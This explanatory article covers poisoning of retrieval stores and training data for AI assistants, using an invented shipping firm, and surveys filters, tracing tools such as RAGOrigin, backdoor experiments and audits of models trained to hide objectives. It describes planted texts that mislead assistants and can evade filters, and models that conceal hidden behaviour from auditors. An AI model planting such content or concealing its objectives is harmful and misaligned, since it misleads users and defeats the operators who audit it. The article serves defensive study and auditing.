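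A planted text has to rank near the top for its question and lead the model to the wrong answer. Genuine text about other subjects ranks lower, so a bigger store gives little protection. With 21 million Wikipedia passages in the store, the attack still worked on 95% of the questions.

Planted texts reached the model for 0.3% of 1,000 questions they did not target and changed none of the answers, so an operator who tested the assistant on a random sample of questions would probably find nothing wrong.

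Zou and colleagues also tried some simple defences. Rewording the question lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 87%. Deleting exact duplicates made no difference. A test of how natural each text looked did not separate planted texts from genuine ones, because a language model had written most of the planted wording. When the system retrieved 50 texts instead of five, genuine texts outnumbered planted ones nine to one, but the attack still worked on 41% of the questions in another set, HotpotQA.

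All this assumes the attacker can add text to the store. That is easy if the store copies pages from the open web or from an encyclopedia that anyone can edit. At Norrvik Shipping, it would take a dishonest employee or a stolen account.

### Reading at random

Suppose an auditor suspects that someone has planted five texts in the store of 2.7 million but doesn't know the subject. The auditor reads texts at random. After reading a share $f$ of the store, the chance of having missed all five is about $(1-f)^5$. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one,

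$$1-(1-f)^5 = 0.95, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = 1-0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45.$$

The auditor has to read 45% of the store, or about 1.2 million texts. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of planted texts, at ten seconds per text.

| Planted texts | Share of the store to read | Texts to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2,547,000 | 7,080 hours |
| 5 | 45% | 1,209,000 | 3,360 hours |
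| 50 | 5.8% | 156,000 | 433 hours |
| 500 | 0.6% | 16,000 | 45 hours |

An attacker who targets a hundred questions is therefore much easier to catch than one who targets a single question. But these figures are for finding one text. To have a 95% chance of finding all five, the auditor would need to read 99% of the store. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises a false text on sight, which they may not manage in ten seconds if the text is fluent and the subject unfamiliar.

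### What filters catch

Researchers have since built filters that screen retrieved texts before the model reads them. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports that, after filtering, this kind of attack succeeded on average for 0.8% to 8% of questions, depending on the question set. Its filter caught every planted text on two of the three sets.

Such results depend on the planted texts used in the test. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences. In at least eight, the planted texts shared a formulaic feature that came from how the original attack software assembled them. When they removed that feature and changed nothing else, 93% of the texts still ranked high enough to be retrieved, but RAGuard, a published filter that they rebuilt, missed 76% of the planted texts, up from 19%. Their review doesn't include *GuardRAG*, so it doesn't show whether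 that filter would do better.

They also found that 12 of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate (the share of genuine texts a filter wrongly flags) at the setting the filter would use in practice. In their own tests, RAGuard flagged about 9.8% of genuine texts. If an auditor ran it over all 2.7 million texts in the store and the error rates stayed the same, it would flag about four of the five planted texts and some 263,000 genuine ones. The auditor would still have 730 hours of reading to do.

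A filter can also look worse than it is. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions and tested a version of a defence called TrustRAG. They first counted the answers that contained the attacker's wrong answer, as many studies do to measure success. The count was 60 both with and without the defence. A second language model then judged whether each answer endorsed the wrong claim, and it counted 35 endorsements without the defence and 11 with it. Some of the defended answers had mentioned the false claim in order to reject it. The judge was unsure about nine or ten answers in each condition, so the true counts may be higher. Telling the model to be wary of unreliable evidence increased the judge's count to 61.

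Detection also depends on how many passages are planted. One detector in the same study, which looked for unusual patterns in the search scores, intercepted 59 of 60 answers containing the wrong claim when the input held one planted passage. It intercepted none when all five retrieved passages could be planted, presumably because a planted passage stands out only among genuine ones.

### From a wrong answer back to its text

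Suppose an employee reports that Norrvik's assistant said the firm is headed by Peter Holt, who has never worked there. If the system logs the passages it retrieves for each question, the auditor can read the five retrieved for that one, not all 1.2 million in the store. If a document caused the answer, at least one of those five passages came from it, because the model received nothing else from the store.

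RAGCharacter, the tool described in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), narrows the search further, from a suspicious document to a suspicious sentence. It records a complete trace of every run. When someone raises an alarm, it uses the trace to rank the stretches of text that look responsible, then replays parts of the run to test their influence.

Researchers have also developed ways to trace a wrong answer when no log exists. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which introduced a method called RAGForensics, proposed a feedback button that sends the question and the wrong answer to a tracing program. RAGOrigin, which Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Who Taught the Lie?*, works from the same kind of report. It sorts the store by similarity to the question, divides the texts into groups of five, and has the model answer the question from each group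 in turn. It stops when enough groups have given answers other than the reported one. This leaves a short list of suspects, and RAGOrigin scores each of them in three ways:

- how close its vector is to the question's vector
- how well it helps a language model predict the wording of the question
- how probable it makes the wrong answer when it is the only text supplied

RAGOrigin puts each score on a common scale, on which 0 is the average for the suspects and 1 is one standard deviation above it, and then averages the three. For Norrvik, with invented numbers:

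| Text | Closeness to the question | Predicts the question | Makes "Peter Holt" probable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted notice | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.23 |
| March press release | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.13 |
| Last year's annual report | −1.2 | −1.3 | −0.8 | −1.10 |

A clustering program then splits the averages into two groups and marks the higher group, here the planted notice, as responsible.

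Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on nine kinds of attack and five sets of questions. It wrongly flagged at most 3% of the genuine texts among the suspects, missed almost none of the planted ones and took about two seconds per report. Deleting the texts it found cut the attacks' success rate to 1% or less. RAGForensics did nearly as well on attacks that push a particular wrong answer, but failed on those meant to make the system refuse to answer. In one such attack, it missed 79% of the planted texts on one question set and 87% on another, because it uses a language model to judge each text and instructions inside the planted texts misled that model.

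RAGOrigin scores texts by how responsible they are for an answer, whether or not they are malicious. If an employee reported that the assistant had named Marta Lind, it would flag last year's annual report, which was accurate when Norrvik published it. The clustering program also always produces a higher-scoring group, so it would flag something even if the wrong answer had come from the weights. Zhang and colleagues treat deciding whether an attack caused the error as a separate step, and they assume that users report errors honestly. A dishonest user could presumably report a correct answer to get a genuine document deleted.

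These methods also can only be used after somebody asks the target question and notices that the answer is wrong. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes TRACE, which works without such a report by identifying the wrong answer in the planted documents beforehand. Its developers found it faster and more accurate than RAGForensics.

An operator could also search in advance by question. Norrvik might list 1,000 questions whose answers matter, run each through the retriever and read the top five passages, which would take about 14 hours at ten seconds per passage. The operator wouldn't have to guess the attacker's exact wording, because in the PoisonedRAG tests the retriever still returned most planted texts when the question was reworded. The search would miss planted documents on subjects the list left out.

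### Two hundred and fifty documents

A planted text can also reach a model during training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many planted documents it takes to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the training text. The documents were meant to make the models write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

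One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much genuine text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, and the five planted texts in the PoisonedRAG store made up about 0.0002% of its texts. Both attacks needed only a small number of documents, and that number hardly depended on the amount of genuine text.

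Smaller experiments produced other behaviours, including a switch from English to German. Examples planted in the later training stage that turns a model into an assistant made models comply with harmful requests. Again, the number of planted examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. But Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted early would survive the full training of a commercial assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and more complicated behaviours might take more documents to plant.

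Their result is also about planted behaviours, and a planted fact could be harder to train into a model. Ordinary text hardly ever contains a rare trigger phrase, so it doesn't counteract the backdoor. A false claim that Peter Holt runs a well-known company would have to outweigh all the genuine articles naming someone else. In a retrieval system, the planted text only has to outrank those articles once, when somebody asks.

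A developer who still has the training text can search it like any other corpus. If 250 documents were planted in 260 billion tokens of text, someone reading at random would have to cover about 1.2% of it for a 95% chance of coming across one. That is about 3.1 billion tokens, or some 77 years of full-time reading at 250 words a minute. Automated checks would find gibberish quickly but would have more trouble with documents that read like normal prose.

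Deleting a planted passage from a retrieval store ends its influence on later answers, but deleting a planted document from the training data after training doesn't remove any backdoor it created in the weights.

### Questioning the weights

An outside auditor usually has only the finished model and has to find a planted behaviour by questioning it. Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally unless the trigger appears. If the trigger could be any sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000, there would be $200{,}000^3 = 8 \times 10^{15}$ possibilities, far too many to try.

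Some hidden behaviours have no single trigger and show up faintly in many answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to have one. *Reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, can have mistaken preferences. The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing such preferences, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, whatever the dish. They then trained it to exploit some of these preferences. The model also exploited others that it had only seen described in the documents, and generally did not reveal this when asked.

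Four teams who knew nothing about this training tried to find out what was wrong. Three of them had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They questioned the model, searched the data and used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can more easily interpret. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and it failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, and since the other three had both the weights and the data, the exercise can't show which an auditor needs more. But part of the cause lay in ordinary documents that a person could search and read, so the teams with the data were partly auditing a corpus.

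AuditBench (2026) turned this kind of exercise into a repeatable test, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours and had learned not to confess to it. AI agents investigated the models with different sets of tools, and some tools that gave good results on their own did not make the agents more successful. Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. Researchers had planted all the behaviours and could check for them, so success on this test doesn't show how many unknown behaviours an audit would miss.

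A planted fact is also hard to find because a model may give a fact in one question format and not in another, as Elhelo and colleagues found. Particular facts became more tied to particular formats during training, and by the end this accounted for 23% of the variation in how confidently the model gave the right answer. Facts that the model first produced in its own words usually carried over to formats such as multiple choice, but facts that it first recognised among given options often did not carry over to open questions. An auditor who only asks "Who runs Norrvik?" could therefore miss a false answer that the model would choose from a list.

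Step-by-step reasoning also changes what a model can recall. When Elhelo and colleagues disabled the components that supported a fact in one format, step-by-step reasoning recovered most of the lost performance, apparently by using components tied to other formats. A thorough audit would therefore test each suspected fact in several formats, with and without reasoning, but it could still test only the facts the auditor had thought of.

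### Tracing an answer to training text

If the training text is public, users can look up documents that may have influenced an answer. OLMoTrace (2025), a tool from the research institute Ai2, lets them do this for Ai2's OLMo models. It highlights stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training text, and clicking on one shows the documents that contain it. The search covers several trillion tokens and takes a few seconds.

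Matching words doesn't prove that a document caused the answer, and the tool's developers warn against assuming it does. The model might have produced the same sentence without that document, or learned the fact from another that put it differently. A false claim copied word for word from a planted article would be easy to find, but backdoors like those in the experiments with 250 documents would be harder. If a backdoor made the model produce random gibberish, the output would probably match nothing, and if it made the model switch to German, the answer would match thousands of ordinary German pages. The method also requires the training text, which most companies that sell language models don't publish.

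*DebugLM* (2026) describes a model trained to tag each answer with its source in the training data. Its tags were about as accurate as those of separate programs that did the same job afterwards. But the model generates the tag in the same way as the rest of its text, and the test used questions it had not seen, so the tag probably reflects what kind of source an answer resembles. A planted document inside a trusted collection might well receive that collection's tag.

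### When the cited passage did not produce the answer

Assistants often cite the documents they search, which can make auditing a corpus seem simpler than it is. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the retrieval services of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all of which can return sources or citations. It describes the citations as "model-generated attributions", meaning that the model writes them and they do not record what it used. None of the four provides a cryptographic record of the stored documents, which would show whether anyone had later altered one.

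*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) distinguishes correct citations, where the cited passage supports the statement, from *faithful* ones, where the model actually relied on that passage. A model can answer from its weights and then cite a passage that happens to agree, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. In an experiment designed to detect this, up to 57% of the citations were unfaithful, though a reader who checked them could still find them all correct.

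A correct citation is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether a statement is true, but an operator who wants to change the answer also needs to know where it came from. Suppose Norrvik's assistant says that the head office is in Bergen and cites the annual report. If the answer came from the weights, updating the report when the firm moves to Oslo may not change it. A planted passage can also affect an answer without being cited. It might cause the assistant to say that Peter Holt runs the firm while citing the genuine press release, so an auditor should read every retrieved passage as well as the cited one.

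A better test is to remove a passage and run the question again. If $D$ is the set of retrieved passages and $a$ the answer, the influence of passage $d$ is

$$I(d) = P(a \mid q, D) - P(a \mid q, D \text{ without } d).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant answers "Bergen" with probability 0.95 when it has the annual report and 0.93 when it doesn't. The report's influence is 0.02, even though the assistant cites it. If removing the planted notice lowers the probability of "Peter Holt" from 0.90 to 0.01, the notice's influence is 0.89, whether or not the assistant cites it.

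Dahal and Xiong ran such tests by removing the planted passages without replacing them, keeping the others in order, and checking whether the wrong answer disappeared. They also tested planted passages alone and one at a time, because passages can mask each other's influence. If two planted notices both name Peter Holt, removing only one may change almost nothing.

They also wrote attacks in which the model gives the wrong answer only when it combines a planted passage with a genuine one. These attacks would probably weaken RAGOrigin's third score, which is computed with one text at a time, because neither passage gives the wrong answer by itself. An auditor who read the planted passage might not find it suspicious either.

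If a system retrieves five passages, an auditor can test every combination, because there are only $2^5 = 32$. The run with no passages shows what the model outputs from its weights alone. The auditor needs a log of the exact text the model received and access to the same version of the model, which a hosting company may since have replaced. If an agent reads 100 pages during a task, there are about $10^{30}$ combinations, so the auditor has to rank the suspicious passages first, as RAGCharacter does, and test only those.

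*Co-LMLM* copies the facts it looks up into its answer, so it needs less of this testing. Its record of lookups comes closer to showing what produced each fact than a citation the model writes does.
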